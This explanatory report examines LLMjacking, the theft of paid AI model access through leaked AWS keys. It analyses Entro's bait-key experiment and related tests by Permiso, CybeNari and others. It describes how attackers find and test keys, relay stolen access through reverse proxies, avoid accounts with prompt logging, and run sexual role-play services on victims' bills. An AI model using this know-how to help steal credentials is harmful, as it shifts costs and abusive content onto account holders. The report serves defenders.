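# Entro Security's leaked AWS key experiment and the theft of access to AI models

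## What is LLMjacking, and how does a leaked AWS key give access to an AI model?

LLMjacking is the unauthorised use of someone else's paid access to a large language model (LLM), usually through stolen credentials. An LLM is an AI system, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, that produces text in response to text. The strongest models need expensive hardware, so most organisations rent them over the internet and pay for what they use. Anyone who gets hold of an organisation's credentials can run the same models at its expense. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term in May 2024.

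Attackers often gain access to AI models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents out servers, storage, databases and AI models. In early 2025, the security firm Entro publicly posted working AWS keys to see what strangers would do with them, and some looked for AI models.

Definitions of LLMjacking vary slightly. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, a Sysdig overview, also counts the use of exposed endpoints, such as model servers that their owners left open to the internet without a password. Freeloading is different because it takes the free AI access built into a product and repackages it for general use. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied 513 open-source projects that do this. They cite a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding tool. The company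 offering the free service bears the loss from freeloading, whereas LLMjacking charges are billed to a paying customer.

### Access keys and their permissions

People sign in to AWS with a password, while programs use an access key. According to AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users*, the key has two parts: an access key ID, which works like a username, and a secret access key, which works like a password. The program signs each request with the secret key, and AWS checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the sender has the key but not who the sender is, so a stranger with a copy can use it as well as the owner can. The security industry calls such credentials "non-human identities" because software uses them instead of people.

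An ordinary access key works until someone deactivates or deletes it. AWS also issues temporary credentials that expire after a set time. AWS recommends these and describes users with long-term keys as "an account security risk".

A key can do only what its permissions allow. Each key belongs to a user within the account, and administrators give that user policies that list permitted and forbidden actions. According to AWS (2025), every request is denied by default and is allowed only if a policy permits the action and none forbids it. The exception is the root user, which comes with the account and has full access.

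A developer might create a key so that a website can store customers' photographs. If the key's policy covers only one storage folder, a thief who finds the key can tamper with the photographs but cannot run an AI model. A developer in a hurry may attach a much broader policy so that AWS never refuses the program's requests, and the thief then gets access to everything else the policy covers. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found that a public web file contained AWS credentials belonging to a bank that regulators class as critical to the global financial system. The credentials gave root access to several services, including the one where the bank kept other secrets.

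### How keys reach the public, and who looks for them

A program needs its key to run, and the quickest place to put the key is in the code or in a settings file beside it. AWS tells customers not to do this, but many do, and when they publish the code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, they publish the key too. Deleting the key from the code later does not fully remove it, because the project's history keeps the earlier version.

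Keys also leak from finished websites. Demir and colleagues scanned about 10 million sites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 283 for AWS. Most of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code a site sends to each visitor's browser. Of the JavaScript exposures, 62% were in bundles that build tools assemble automatically, so a developer who checks only the original source code would miss them.

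GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Developers also published far more code. The number of commits (saved changes to code) grew by 43% over the same period, so the rise in leaks doesn't necessarily mean that developers became more careless. GitGuardian also reports that 54% of developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

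A leaked key may keep working for a long time. Credentials in the website study had been exposed for 12 months on average, although those for cloud services had been exposed for less time. When GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Searching for keys is easy because keys of one kind look alike. AWS documents that the ID of every long-term key begins with the same four letters, so a program can pick it out of millions of files. Defenders have built free tools to do this. TruffleHog, which Demir and colleagues used, recognises more than 800 types of secret, and *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes another, Shhgit, that scans public code sites continuously. A thief can run the same kind of program. Most of the apparent keys it finds won't work. In the website study, only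 283 of 1,515 apparent AWS credentials did. But a thief can test each one with a single harmless request, so a low success rate hardly matters. Morin warns that anything exposed to the internet will attract scanning and testing, often within hours.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service customers use to run AI models. It offers more than 100 models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others, according to AWS's *Overview*. With one AWS account, customers can use all but a few that require special approval, and they don't need a separate key for each developer's models.

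The account's owner doesn't need to have any interest in AI. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* (2025), every AWS account is signed up for Bedrock along with the other AWS services, and the owner pays nothing for Bedrock until someone uses it. A key that a developer made years ago for an unrelated job can therefore run AI models if its permissions are broad enough. Probably nobody is watching such an account for model charges.

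In 2024, customers also had to ask AWS to switch on the models they wanted. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, the Sysdig report that introduced the term, thought this step "more of a speed bump" for attackers than a real obstacle. AWS removed it in October 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). Under the current rules in AWS's *Request access to models*, the account still needs a valid payment method, and a customer's first use of Anthropic's models generally requires a short form. Otherwise, only permission policies now limit access, and in *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS tells customers who relied on the old switch to write policies instead. Entro ran its experiment before the change, when a thief could hold a key with every necessary permission and still find the model switched off.

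### One request, from key to bill

A company might use a program to summarise customer letters. The program combines a letter with an instruction, names the Claude model it wants, signs the request with its access key and sends it to Bedrock. AWS checks the signature, identifies the user and checks the policies. It also checks that the account is within its quota, the cap on how much text the account may process in a given time. The model then writes the summary, Bedrock returns it to the program, and AWS adds the charge to the account's bill. Hou and colleagues describe a similar sequence for AI services in general.

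The charge depends on the number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list puts the standard price of Claude Sonnet 5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the letter and instruction come to 2,000 tokens and the summary to 500, the company pays 0.6 cents for the input and 0.75 cents for the output, a total of about 1.4 cents. A thief runs up a large bill by sending many such requests.

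A thief who has the leaked key can also send requests to the model and get answers. The signature is valid because the key is real, and the policy allows the action because it allows it to the key's owner. The thief chooses the text of the request and receives the answer, but the company gets the bill. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes how an intruder uses or sells the access while the account holder is responsible for the charges. The thief's requests also count against the company's quota. Brucato points out that heavy use can exhaust it, and the company's own program then stops working.

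### What the logs record

The theft leaves traces, but how detailed they are depends on which of two logs the account holder has. CloudTrail, the general log of activity in an AWS account, is on from the day the account opens. For an ordinary model request, it records the time, the credential, the sender's network address and software, and the model, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. It does not record the prompt (the text the user sends) or the answer. Invocation logging, a Bedrock setting, stores both but is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

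| | CloudTrail | Invocation logging |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Credential, time and model | Yes | Yes |
| Sender's network address | Yes | No |
| Prompt and answer | No | Yes |
| Token counts | For streamed answers, in a separate entry | Yes |

CloudTrail also records failed requests, with an error code. An investigator can use it to show that someone at an unfamiliar IP address tried to use a Claude model at three in the morning, and whether AWS refused. CloudTrail does not show what the person asked the model to do. Invocation logging can record prompts, but only those sent after it is switched on.

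### The case that gave LLMjacking its name

The attack that Sysdig reported in May 2024 started on a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The attackers broke in through a flaw that had been publicly catalogued since 2021, copied the cloud credentials they found and used them to enter the victim's cloud environment. A thief who finds a working key on GitHub can skip the break-in, but the rest of the attack is much the same.

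Sysdig's researchers traced the attackers' requests to a script that checked credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI. To check a credential, the script sent requests that asked for no useful text but whose replies revealed whether the credential could reach a model and what its quotas were. Because there was no model output to charge for, the account owner would have had little early warning from the bill. The script also looked up logging settings where it could, which Brucato took as an effort to keep later prompts hidden. On Bedrock, the attackers wanted access to Claude models, then in versions 2 and 3.

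Brucato believed that the attackers planned to sell the access. His main evidence was a program called OAI Reverse Proxy. A reverse proxy relays many users' requests to a model while hiding the credentials used to pay for them, so a seller could serve customers from a pool of stolen keys without revealing the keys. The checking script referred to this program, and attempts to use the models carried a software label that matched it. This is good evidence that the attackers used a relay, but weaker evidence of a sale, since a group sharing stolen access among friends could use the same program. Sysdig also found a proxy of this type running openly on the internet but had no evidence linking it to the attack. Brucato mentioned extracting a model's training data as another possible motive. Later investigations did find a resale market, which made the 2024 suspicion look well founded.

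According to Brucato, the relay's stated policy is not to use any AWS key that has invocation logging on. Accounts with full logs may therefore be abused less, and researchers may have no prompts to read from the accounts where most of the abuse happens.

### How far the comparison with cryptojacking holds

Sysdig modelled the name LLMjacking on cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Morin calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", and AWS lists it under resource hijacking. Attackers were hunting for keys before they took an interest in AI models. *IssueGuard* (2026), a paper on preventing leaks, cites an article headlined "Cryptojackers steal AWS credentials from GitHub in 5 minutes". In both crimes, a stolen credential is worth money even if the victim has no data worth taking. Morin asked in Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud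 Credentials* why attackers would bother to sort through data when they could sell the access.

LLMjacking is less like cryptocurrency mining in how the thief works. To mine cryptocurrency in someone's cloud account, a thief typically has to start servers and install mining software, and the owner can find both. A thief using Bedrock doesn't need to do either, because the models already run on machines that AWS manages. The thief's requests may look like the account's normal traffic or a colleague's first experiments with AI.

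The product also differs from mined cryptocurrency, which is interchangeable and can be sold on an open market. A language model's output is valuable only to someone who wants that particular answer, so the thief must either have a use for it or find customers who do. Those customers may ask for anything, including things the account holder would never want associated with its name. If invocation logging was off, the account holder has a CloudTrail entry showing that its credential was used to make the request, but no copy of the request's contents.

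## What did Entro do, and what did it observe?

Entro sells software that finds and monitors non-human identities such as AWS keys. Cabra reported the results of Entro's experiment in *LLMjacking in the Wild*, a post on the company's website. The post has no date, but Mishra (2025) covered the findings for the news site GBHackers by 4 March 2025, in *LLMjacking – Hackers Abuse GenAI With AWS NHIs to Hijack Cloud LLMs*, so Entro probably published them around the start of that month. Cabra does not say when the experiment began or how long it ran.

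### The bait keys

Entro created what Cabra calls "a few dedicated AWS environments" and made bait keys for them, which are credentials exposed on purpose to watch who uses them. It posted the keys in public code on GitHub, on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and in developers' forums on Reddit.

The keys worked, but their permissions covered only particular services, including file storage and AI models. Someone using a key could look around the account and ask to run a model, but Entro had set the permissions so that AWS would refuse. For every request, Entro recorded the time, the sender's IP address, the API call and the user-agent string, which is the label software sends to identify itself.

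Other researchers have often used canary tokens, bait credentials that grant nothing useful and raise an alert when someone tries them. The visitor gets no further, and the owner learns little about what the visitor wanted. Entro's keys let visitors get real answers to some questions, such as whether the account had a certain model, and then carry on. This makes the design better suited to studying LLMjacking than a simple alarm.

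### From first contact to the models

The first attempt to use a key came an average of 17 minutes after exposure, and the fastest came after nine minutes. Most requests came from Python software, identified in their user-agent strings as botocore, part of AWS's toolkit for Python programmers, or python-requests, a general tool for sending web requests. A smaller group had a web browser's user-agent string. Cabra also describes a script checking that a key worked, followed by a browser session.

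The early requests were for information. One visitor started with GetCostAndUsage, a call that returns an account's spending. Cabra thinks the visitor wanted to judge the account's value, which is plausible, since extra charges are harder to notice in a large bill. Cabra does not report whether AWS answered the call.

Another visitor successfully called GetFoundationModelAvailability nine times in a row from a browser. Each call returns the status of one named model, according to AWS's reference page for programmers, *get_foundation_model_availability*, so the visitor checked at most nine models from a much larger catalogue. Cabra describes this as listing the models available in the account, which is slightly inaccurate. The names of the models might have shown what the visitor was after, but Cabra does not list them and mentions GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek only as examples.

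Entro then logged hundreds of attempts to run models, all using InvokeModel, the call that sends a prompt to a model on Bedrock. Cabra describes the effort as automated and persistent, with visitors trying one model after another, including Anthropic's Claude. Entro's permissions blocked every attempt, so no model produced any output. Cabra also quotes a cost of more than $46,000 a day, but that figure comes from someone else's estimate, not from this experiment.

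### What the 17 minutes measures

The average time to first contact was seventeen minutes. Cabra doesn't say when someone first tried to run a model, so the delay between the two is unknown. Cabra also doesn't give the number of keys, the spread of the times or the results for each site.

The published average of 17 minutes and minimum of nine limit how long the longest wait could have been. If Entro posted three keys, one on each site, the three waits add up to 51 minutes, so the longest was at most 33 minutes. With ten keys, the longest could have been up to 89 minutes.

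These limits are hard to reconcile with a test by another security company, Clutch Security. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used Clutch's GitHub keys within minutes, its Pastebin keys within hours, and its Reddit keys after one to five days. If one of Entro's keys had gone unused for a full day, Entro would have needed about 180 keys to keep the average at 17 minutes, and it probably didn't post that many from a few environments. Either strangers found Entro's Reddit keys far sooner than Clutch's, or the average leaves out some keys, such as any that nobody tried.

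It's also unclear how many of the first visitors were thieves, because security companies also search for leaked keys and test the ones they find. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) describes posting canary tokens on GitHub during an internship at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. Alerts began within minutes, and almost all of them came from one company. In The CyberWire's interview *Leaking your AWS API keys, on purpose?* (2024), Pack identified the company as GitGuardian and said that AWS had tested the key even earlier. Only a couple of the requests came from addresses with a record of similar internet scanning.

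GitGuardian tells customers in *lessons on secrets security from datadog research* that scanners, including its own, will set off an exposed decoy within minutes. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that the company's scanners had confirmed 64,024 publicly exposed AWS keys as working by August 2026.

If Entro counted visitors like these, its average partly measures how fast the security industry reacts. There is some evidence that it didn't, since its fastest time was nine minutes, whereas GitGuardian reached Pack's keys within seconds of AWS. Entro may have removed known scanners before calculating the average, although Cabra doesn't mention this and treats every visitor as an attacker.

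Who made the first call matters less to someone who has just leaked a key, because thieves can use the same scanners. Given these times, a developer who notices the mistake after an hour should assume that a stranger already has the key. The times don't support a more precise claim, such as that owners have 17 minutes to act.

### Browser labels and the missing identity check

Cabra concludes that people, as well as bots, tried the keys. Cabra bases this on requests with "Mozilla" in the user-agent string, taking the word to mean the Firefox browser, but nearly all browsers include it. A program can also send any user-agent string its author chooses. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translated account of a similar test, warns that user-agent data is easy to falsify.

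A browser is also an odd way to use an access key, since the AWS website normally asks for a password. A visitor with only a key could have taken an extra step to open a browser session, which would suggest a person with some skill and interest in the account. Otherwise, the visitor was running a script with a browser's label, which would be more automation. Human visitors remain a reasonable guess. The intervals between requests might help to tell people from scripts, since people tend to pause irregularly, but Entro did not publish them.

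Entro never saw the attackers call GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account and user that a key belongs to and is a common first test of whether a key works. Cabra also suggests that they avoided it because defenders watch for it. Entro was more confident in later write-ups. In its contribution to *The Ultimate Guide to Non-Human Identities Report*, it calls the call's absence "an early sign of sophistication", and in a forum summary of the experiment it states as fact that the attackers avoided the call to stay hidden.

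The logs record that nobody ran the identity check, but not why. Any successful request proves that a key works, so a visitor who wants AI models can skip the check and ask about the models straight away, which is a simpler explanation than stealth. Also, if only four or five people or programs tried the keys, it would not be very surprising that none of them ran the check.

The visitors' later behaviour also suggests they were not trying to be stealthy, since hundreds of failed attempts to run models would stand out in CloudTrail. Criminals elsewhere have not avoided the check either. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes two credential-harvesting platforms whose first step was that check.

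The absence of GetCallerIdentity may mean that Entro filtered out harmless scanners or that few of them came. Security companies have as much reason as thieves to use this standard test, so the call would probably have appeared if their scanners had visited and Entro had kept their requests in the data. However, a scanner may use a different call.

Entro has a commercial interest in how readers understand these results. Cabra is its director of product marketing, and the post recommends real-time detection and automatic replacement of leaked credentials, which is close to what Entro sells. Skilled, stealthy attackers make a better case for buying protection than a few crude scripts do, so Entro's interpretations call for more caution, though this is no reason to think it invented its logs. Entro also published selected screenshots instead of the full logs, so outsiders cannot check the interpretations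 against the data.

### How strong is the evidence of LLMjacking?

The attempts to run models are the strongest finding. A company that tests leaked keys to warn their owners only needs to know whether a key works, so it has little reason to request one AI model after another, hundreds of times. Some visitors almost certainly wanted access to AI models, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the average time, the browser labels or the missing identity check.

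Their purpose in using the models is less certain. Cabra writes that they were trying to generate content and intended to run "illicit AI ops". But a request to a model can also be a test of the key, as it was for the script in Brucato's 2024 report. McCloskey's two platforms also tried several Anthropic models to test what a key could do. The people who used Entro's keys may have been sorting keys for later use or sale. Their prompts might have shown which it was, but Cabra quotes none.

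Cabra does not say how many separate visitors made the hundreds of attempts. Entro may have raised the count by blocking them all, since a script that moves on to the next model after each refusal will produce a long list of failures by itself. If Entro had let one cheap model answer, such a script might have stopped searching, and the next prompt might have shown what its owner wanted. But Entro had good reason to refuse, because it would have been paying for a stranger's requests and allowing whatever content they produced.

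Cabra describes a sequence in which attackers find a key, explore the account, check the models and then try to use them. Entro observed each of these steps, but Cabra does not follow any single visitor through all of them. The visitor who looked up the spending, the one who made nine checks and those who tried to run models could all have been different. Cabra also writes that attackers moved on to generating content after they "confirmed they could invoke" a model such as Claude. They can't have confirmed that, because Entro's permissions kept them from invoking it. At most, they had learned that the account had the model. Cabra also claims that the attackers held back from running prompts at first to avoid costs and alarms, but a script that makes simple checks before larger requests would leave the same record, even if its author had no such motive.

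Entro's limits may not have been the only ones in force. Clark (2024) explains in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* that AWS automatically attaches a quarantine policy to keys it finds in public GitHub code. AWS's October 2024 version of the policy blocks InvokeModel but not the spending and availability checks. Cabra does not say whether AWS quarantined any of the keys. If it did, the visitors' attempts are still evidence of what they wanted, but Entro's settings were not the only thing stopping them.

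### Errors in later accounts

Mishra correctly gave the times as 17 minutes on average and nine at the fastest, but Cyber Security News' *Hackers Hijacking Access to Cloud-based AI Models With Exposed Keys* got them wrong. Its headline ends "in 19 Minutes", a number that is not in Cabra's post. The article also says the first calls arrived "within 9-17 minutes", as if the average were an upper limit. Since the fastest attempt took less time than the average, at least one other must have taken longer than 17 minutes. The article also contains several precise figures that Cabra does not give.

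| Cyber Security News | Cabra's post |
|---|---|
| Attackers compromise AI systems in under 19 minutes | First contact after 17 minutes on average, nine at the fastest |
| More than 1,200 attempts an hour to run models | "Hundreds" of attempts, with no hourly rate |
| 63% of first visits from Python tools, 37% from Firefox | A majority automated and a "subset" from a browser, with no percentages |
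| Attackers took model settings and data in 22% of incidents | No such percentage |
| More than 14,000 deepfake images in a separate Microsoft case | Mentions deepfakes in that case, without a count |

Cyber Security News names no other source for these numbers, so they should not count as results of the experiment.

Entro has also described its own findings imprecisely. Its forum summary calls the nine-minute visit the "fastest exploitation attempt", although the original post gives nine minutes as the fastest first contact. In *From IAM to “I’m In”*, a July post promoting Entro's protection for a new type of Bedrock key, Cabra (2025) writes that the research showed attackers exploiting stolen credentials, "often within minutes", to use AI services. The experiment showed contact within minutes, but the attempts to use the models came later, at an unstated time, and failed.

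A chart in the original post compares how quickly strangers tried keys left on different sites. It sits directly below Entro's own times, so a reader could easily mistake it for the missing breakdown of the 17-minute average. The caption credits CybeNari, whose separate study generally used one canary token per service and did not test Reddit. Cyber Security News repeated the caption without the credit in its account of Entro's research.

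## Do other tests and criminal tools show the same pattern?

Entro blocked every request to run a model, so its logs don't show what a thief would have done with one. Permiso, a company that detects the misuse of credentials, had already run a test without that limit. It first saw a stranger abusing a client's Bedrock access in February 2024. Several more cases followed, and nearly all began with a key exposed on GitHub. None of the clients had invocation logging on, so Permiso could not tell what the thieves wanted from the models. In June 2024 it set up its own AWS account with the logging on and let the models answer. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes the results.

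### Permiso's key, June to August 2024

Permiso put the key in a file on GitHub on 25 June. Within minutes, strangers were trying to use it on Bedrock and other services. AWS found the key the same day and emailed Permiso advice on dealing with the leak, but Permiso left the key working for the test. Visitors from 12 networks kept trying Bedrock over the following weeks. On 1 August AWS found the key exposed again and attached its quarantine policy, which did not yet cover Bedrock.

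On 5 August one visitor's requests to run models jumped into the thousands. AWS blocked the account's use of Bedrock on 6 August, about 35 hours after the jump and 42 days after the first misuse. The models answered more than 75,000 requests over two days. If most of those fell within the 35 hours, the visitor averaged about 36 a minute.

Almost all the requests came from one IP address in Moldova. The prompts showed that someone was running a sexual role-play service, whose users were chatting with AI characters at Permiso's expense. A small part of the content concerned child sexual abuse. The test cost Permiso $3,500, according to Krebs on Security (2024), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. Most of that paid for the 75,000 answers, at less than five cents each.

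Permiso never identified the service. Almost every character name its researchers looked up also appeared on Chub AI, a site where people share role-play characters. Chub told Krebs on Security that it runs its own models on its own infrastructure and takes no part in such attacks. The names are weak evidence of a link to Chub, because anyone can copy a public character into another service.

Krebs on Security also reported that the chat service was using the key "within minutes". In Permiso's timeline, only the first attempts came that fast, and the heavy use came 41 days later. Permiso doesn't explain the gap. People who test keys may have passed this one on to someone running a service, or one of the first people to try it may have kept it until they needed it. A few failed or trivial requests soon after a leak can therefore come weeks before the expensive ones. The people who tried Entro's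 keys may have been at that early stage.

AWS emailed Permiso a warning on the first day, so the 42 days don't measure how slowly AWS reacts. An owner who switched off the key that day would have avoided the August charges. The test shows what could happen to an owner who missed the email.

Permiso's visitor may also be unusual for using an account with invocation logging turned on. More careful operators avoid such accounts, so this kind of test would miss them, and they may use stolen models for other purposes.

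The visitor whom Entro took for a person at a browser was probably a script, because it closely matches activity that Permiso logged. The visitor made nine calls to GetFoundationModelAvailability, which the AWS website normally sends when someone looks through the model catalogue. Permiso found attackers sending the same call from their own programs, and one of its published log entries has a Chrome browser's user-agent string, which begins with "Mozilla".

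### The site makes a large difference

The chart Entro borrowed came from CybeNari, a security consultancy that left canary tokens in 13 kinds of places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the times to first use. A token on npm, a library of JavaScript packages, was first used in less than 60 seconds. The time was 119 seconds on PyPI, the equivalent for Python, and 127 seconds on GitHub. It was 50 minutes on Pastebin, 47 hours on a web server, and 6.9 days on DockerHub, where developers share packaged applications.

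Cabra's caption describes these times as averages, but most places had only one token, so their times are single measurements. A second token on the same site might have given a very different result. The prog.world translation also says at one point that the GitHub token lasted only a few seconds, but CybeNari's original English, quoted in *Cuidado con los secretos divulgados en las nubes*, says about two minutes.

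CybeNari recorded no attempts to use tokens left on GitLab or Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, or on JSFiddle, a site for trying out web code. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) offers some support for the GitLab result, since its author posted a key there and saw no attackers in a week. The author suspects that GitLab has too few public projects to attract thieves and that GitHub is easier to search because it publishes a running feed of new activity.

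Two empty results don't show that a site is safe, though. Nobody touched the tokens that CybeNari left in public cloud storage until it posted the storage addresses elsewhere. Yet Sysdig investigated a real intrusion that began with AWS credentials in public storage. The intruder then abused Bedrock and started expensive servers for training models.

CybeNari was not studying AI, but its visitors' more common calls included InvokeModel, which Entro logged hundreds of times. This is useful support for Entro's main finding because it comes from a separate researcher who isn't selling a defense against LLMjacking in particular. The evidence is incomplete because the alert service kept details of only about 70% of the events.

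Like Entro, CybeNari had trouble telling thieves from other visitors. Its author suspected that legitimate services, which download and run every new package, had set off some of the npm and PyPI tokens. The author concluded that one IP address was clearly an attacker because it tried tokens from both libraries, but a security company that scans both would leave the same trace.

The author also ran the 45 visiting addresses through 92 reputation checkers. Only nine of the 4,140 results flagged an address as suspicious or malicious. The author concluded that such checkers are useless against this kind of attack. That may be true, but harmless visitors would also produce clean results.

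### Keys that thieves took from decoy servers

In 2026 two groups of researchers put bait keys on honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked, and recorded when each visitor took a key and when somebody used it. Scanners send requests to servers across the internet for settings files that the owners never meant to publish, and the honeypots returned fake ones.

The first of these studies, CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), ran for five days in May. The first AWS call came 30 to 105 seconds after the theft in six cases and 37 minutes after it in a seventh. In several cases one machine took the key and another, which had never visited the decoy, used it. So the thieves either ran several machines or passed keys on almost immediately. Attempts continued for at least 17 hours after the researchers took the server down.

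CyberDesserts reports no calls to Bedrock, even though its decoys posed as AI servers. The visitor it followed most closely ran GetCallerIdentity and then tried file storage, email and notifications, which are useful for data theft and spam. Even on apparent AI servers, then, the thieves were not necessarily looking for AI models.

The second study did catch thieves trying to use Bedrock. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes honeypots that hrbrmstr runs with Glenn Thorpe. On 29 August, one of them gave 17 sets of canary credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Ten seconds later, the machine was using them to request answers from Nova Micro, which hrbrmstr describes as Amazon's cheapest text model. AWS refused all 19 requests. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took a credential and ten seconds later made one request, which also failed.

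Nineteen requests across 17 sets of credentials is roughly one each, which looks more like a check of whether newly collected credentials worked than an attempt to use a model. hrbrmstr considers resale, direct use and exploration of the account as possible motives, and the refused requests don't rule out any of them. The decoys could not have revealed much more, because their credentials had a policy that denied every action.

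The post is inconsistent in places. Its description gives 53 stolen credentials and its body gives 52. It counts 25 refused calls by two operators, but also describes a burst of 34 calls by one of them, nearly all of which failed. The description says that the thieves tried Bedrock within ten seconds of "each theft", but the body gives that timing for only two occasions. For the second, the honeypots' logs did not record the Brussels machine, so the timing depends on the records of the service that issued the credential. None of this casts much doubt on the Tokyo case, which the post describes in detail.

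These visitors posed as AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot, and switched between dozens or hundreds of user-agent strings in a single run. This behaviour makes it unlikely that they were security companies hoping to warn an owner, which remains a possible explanation in the GitHub tests.

### What the criminals' own tools do

Logs seldom show why visitors did what they did, but the tools that criminals use on stolen keys can offer clues. Datadog, a company that monitors cloud systems, examined such tools, including a control panel called KMON_NOC. McCloskey, writing for Datadog, found that the panel marks which AWS keys also work on Bedrock and lets its users copy and export them. Datadog could see only the code that runs in a user's browser, so it had to infer what the server does. Machines linked to the panel had been trying since 31 August to steal credentials from more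 than 80 of Datadog's customers, according to *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the research.

Datadog also found two unrelated scripts on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. Each script works through a list of keys, identifies their owners, tries Bedrock in several AWS data-centre regions, and saves the keys that work. The one McCloskey examined most closely usually tests small, cheap models, but it has a separate mode for Anthropic's Claude. If AWS returns the error for an account that has not submitted Anthropic's form, the script stops trying Claude models in that region. Code comments mention Opus 5 and Fable 5, so somebody was keeping the script up to date.

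That script can also look up an account's promotional credits, which AWS gives some customers to spend on its services. It does this only after a model has responded. The credits show how much a thief could use before the owner has to pay, and presumably what the key might sell for. One of Entro's visitors instead looked up past spending, which also gives an idea of the account's value.

The script checks a key, lists the models and tries them in one run, so a single visitor could plausibly have gone through nearly all the steps Cabra described. That visitor wouldn't have needed patience or skill, because the script already sets the order of the steps.

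The tools also weaken Entro's suggestion that its visitors skipped GetCallerIdentity to avoid detection. Both scripts identify each key's owner, KMON_NOC uses the check too, and so did the visitor in the CyberDesserts study and the second operator in hrbrmstr's. If these criminals feared detection, it didn't stop them from using a convenient test. The tools came to light more than a year after Entro's experiment, so they can't show what Entro's visitors were thinking. The thieves hrbrmstr caught trying Bedrock are a simpler precedent, because the post describes them going straight to the model without checking identity first.

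Datadog looked for similar behaviour among its customers and found it in 12 organisations within 30 days. Antipov reports that most of the attempts failed early, when AWS refused to list the models in one region after another. In one organisation the visitor got the list, but AWS then refused the requests to Anthropic's models, which is about as far as Entro's visitors got.

Datadog did not link the scripts to any of these incidents, and the figure of 12 is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations it searched. But the accounts belonged to real customers, so the behaviour Entro saw with the keys it leaked deliberately also occurs outside experiments.

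### Why ten seconds is not a hundred times faster than 17 minutes

| Test | Year | Where the key was | Clock starts | Time to first use | Could models answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso | 2024 | GitHub | Posting | "Within minutes" | Yes |
| CybeNari | By early 2025 | 13 kinds of place | Posting | Under 60 seconds to 6.9 days; never on some sites | No |
| Entro | By early 2025 | GitHub, Pastebin, Reddit | Posting | 17 minutes on average, nine at the fastest | No |
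| CyberDesserts | 2026 | Decoy AI servers | Theft | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in one | No Bedrock requests reported |
| hrbrmstr | 2026 | Decoy servers | Theft | Ten seconds, twice | No |

Entro's test and hrbrmstr's measured different things. Entro's average of 17 minutes, or 1,020 seconds, includes both the time until a stranger finds a posted key and the time until the stranger uses it. On hrbrmstr's decoy server, timing starts when the thief takes the key, so the search isn't counted. The hundredfold difference between the results therefore isn't evidence that attackers became a hundred times faster in a year and a half.

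If each of Entro's first visitors also needed ten seconds to use a key after finding it, Entro's 17-minute average would consist of 16 minutes and 50 seconds to find the key and ten seconds to use it. Attackers working at the same speed could therefore have produced both results.

Thieves can take many hours to find a leaked token. CybeNari's token was in a file on a public web server, much like the bait in the 2026 studies, and nobody used it for 47 hours. The thief may have used it within seconds of taking the file. If CybeNari had measured from the theft, the table could have listed the same event as ten seconds.

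Very fast use of leaked keys is not new. *it takes hackers 1 minute to find and abuse credentials exposed* (2020) describes a test in which researchers at Comparitech, a technology review site, published AWS keys on GitHub and logged what strangers did with them. Strangers found the keys and first abused them within a minute of posting, according to Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*.

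The tests that posted keys on GitHub share a starting point, and their times show no clear trend toward getting shorter. The times were one minute in 2020, "within minutes" for Permiso in 2024, and about two minutes for CybeNari. GitHub also affects these times because, according to ramimac.me, it slightly delays its public feed to give its scanner a chance to find a leaked key before thieves do.

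## Who uses the stolen access, what does it cost, and what stops it?

Permiso's logs showed one chat service running on one leaked key. Sysdig gathered a larger set of prompts by monitoring attackers' use of Bedrock for several months in 2024, and its *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports more than 85,000 requests. On most days attackers sent a few hundred, but 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. The first burst averaged more than five requests a second, so software was either relaying messages from many people or generating them itself.

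About 95% of the prompts were role-play, most of it sexual. Many people who enjoy this kind of chat use SillyTavern, a program that provides the chat window but no model. They have to connect it to a model and pay for what they use. Long conversations are expensive because the program resends much of the earlier conversation with each new message. According to Sysdig, a market in cheap access grew up around these users, with reverse proxies to protect the sellers' credentials.

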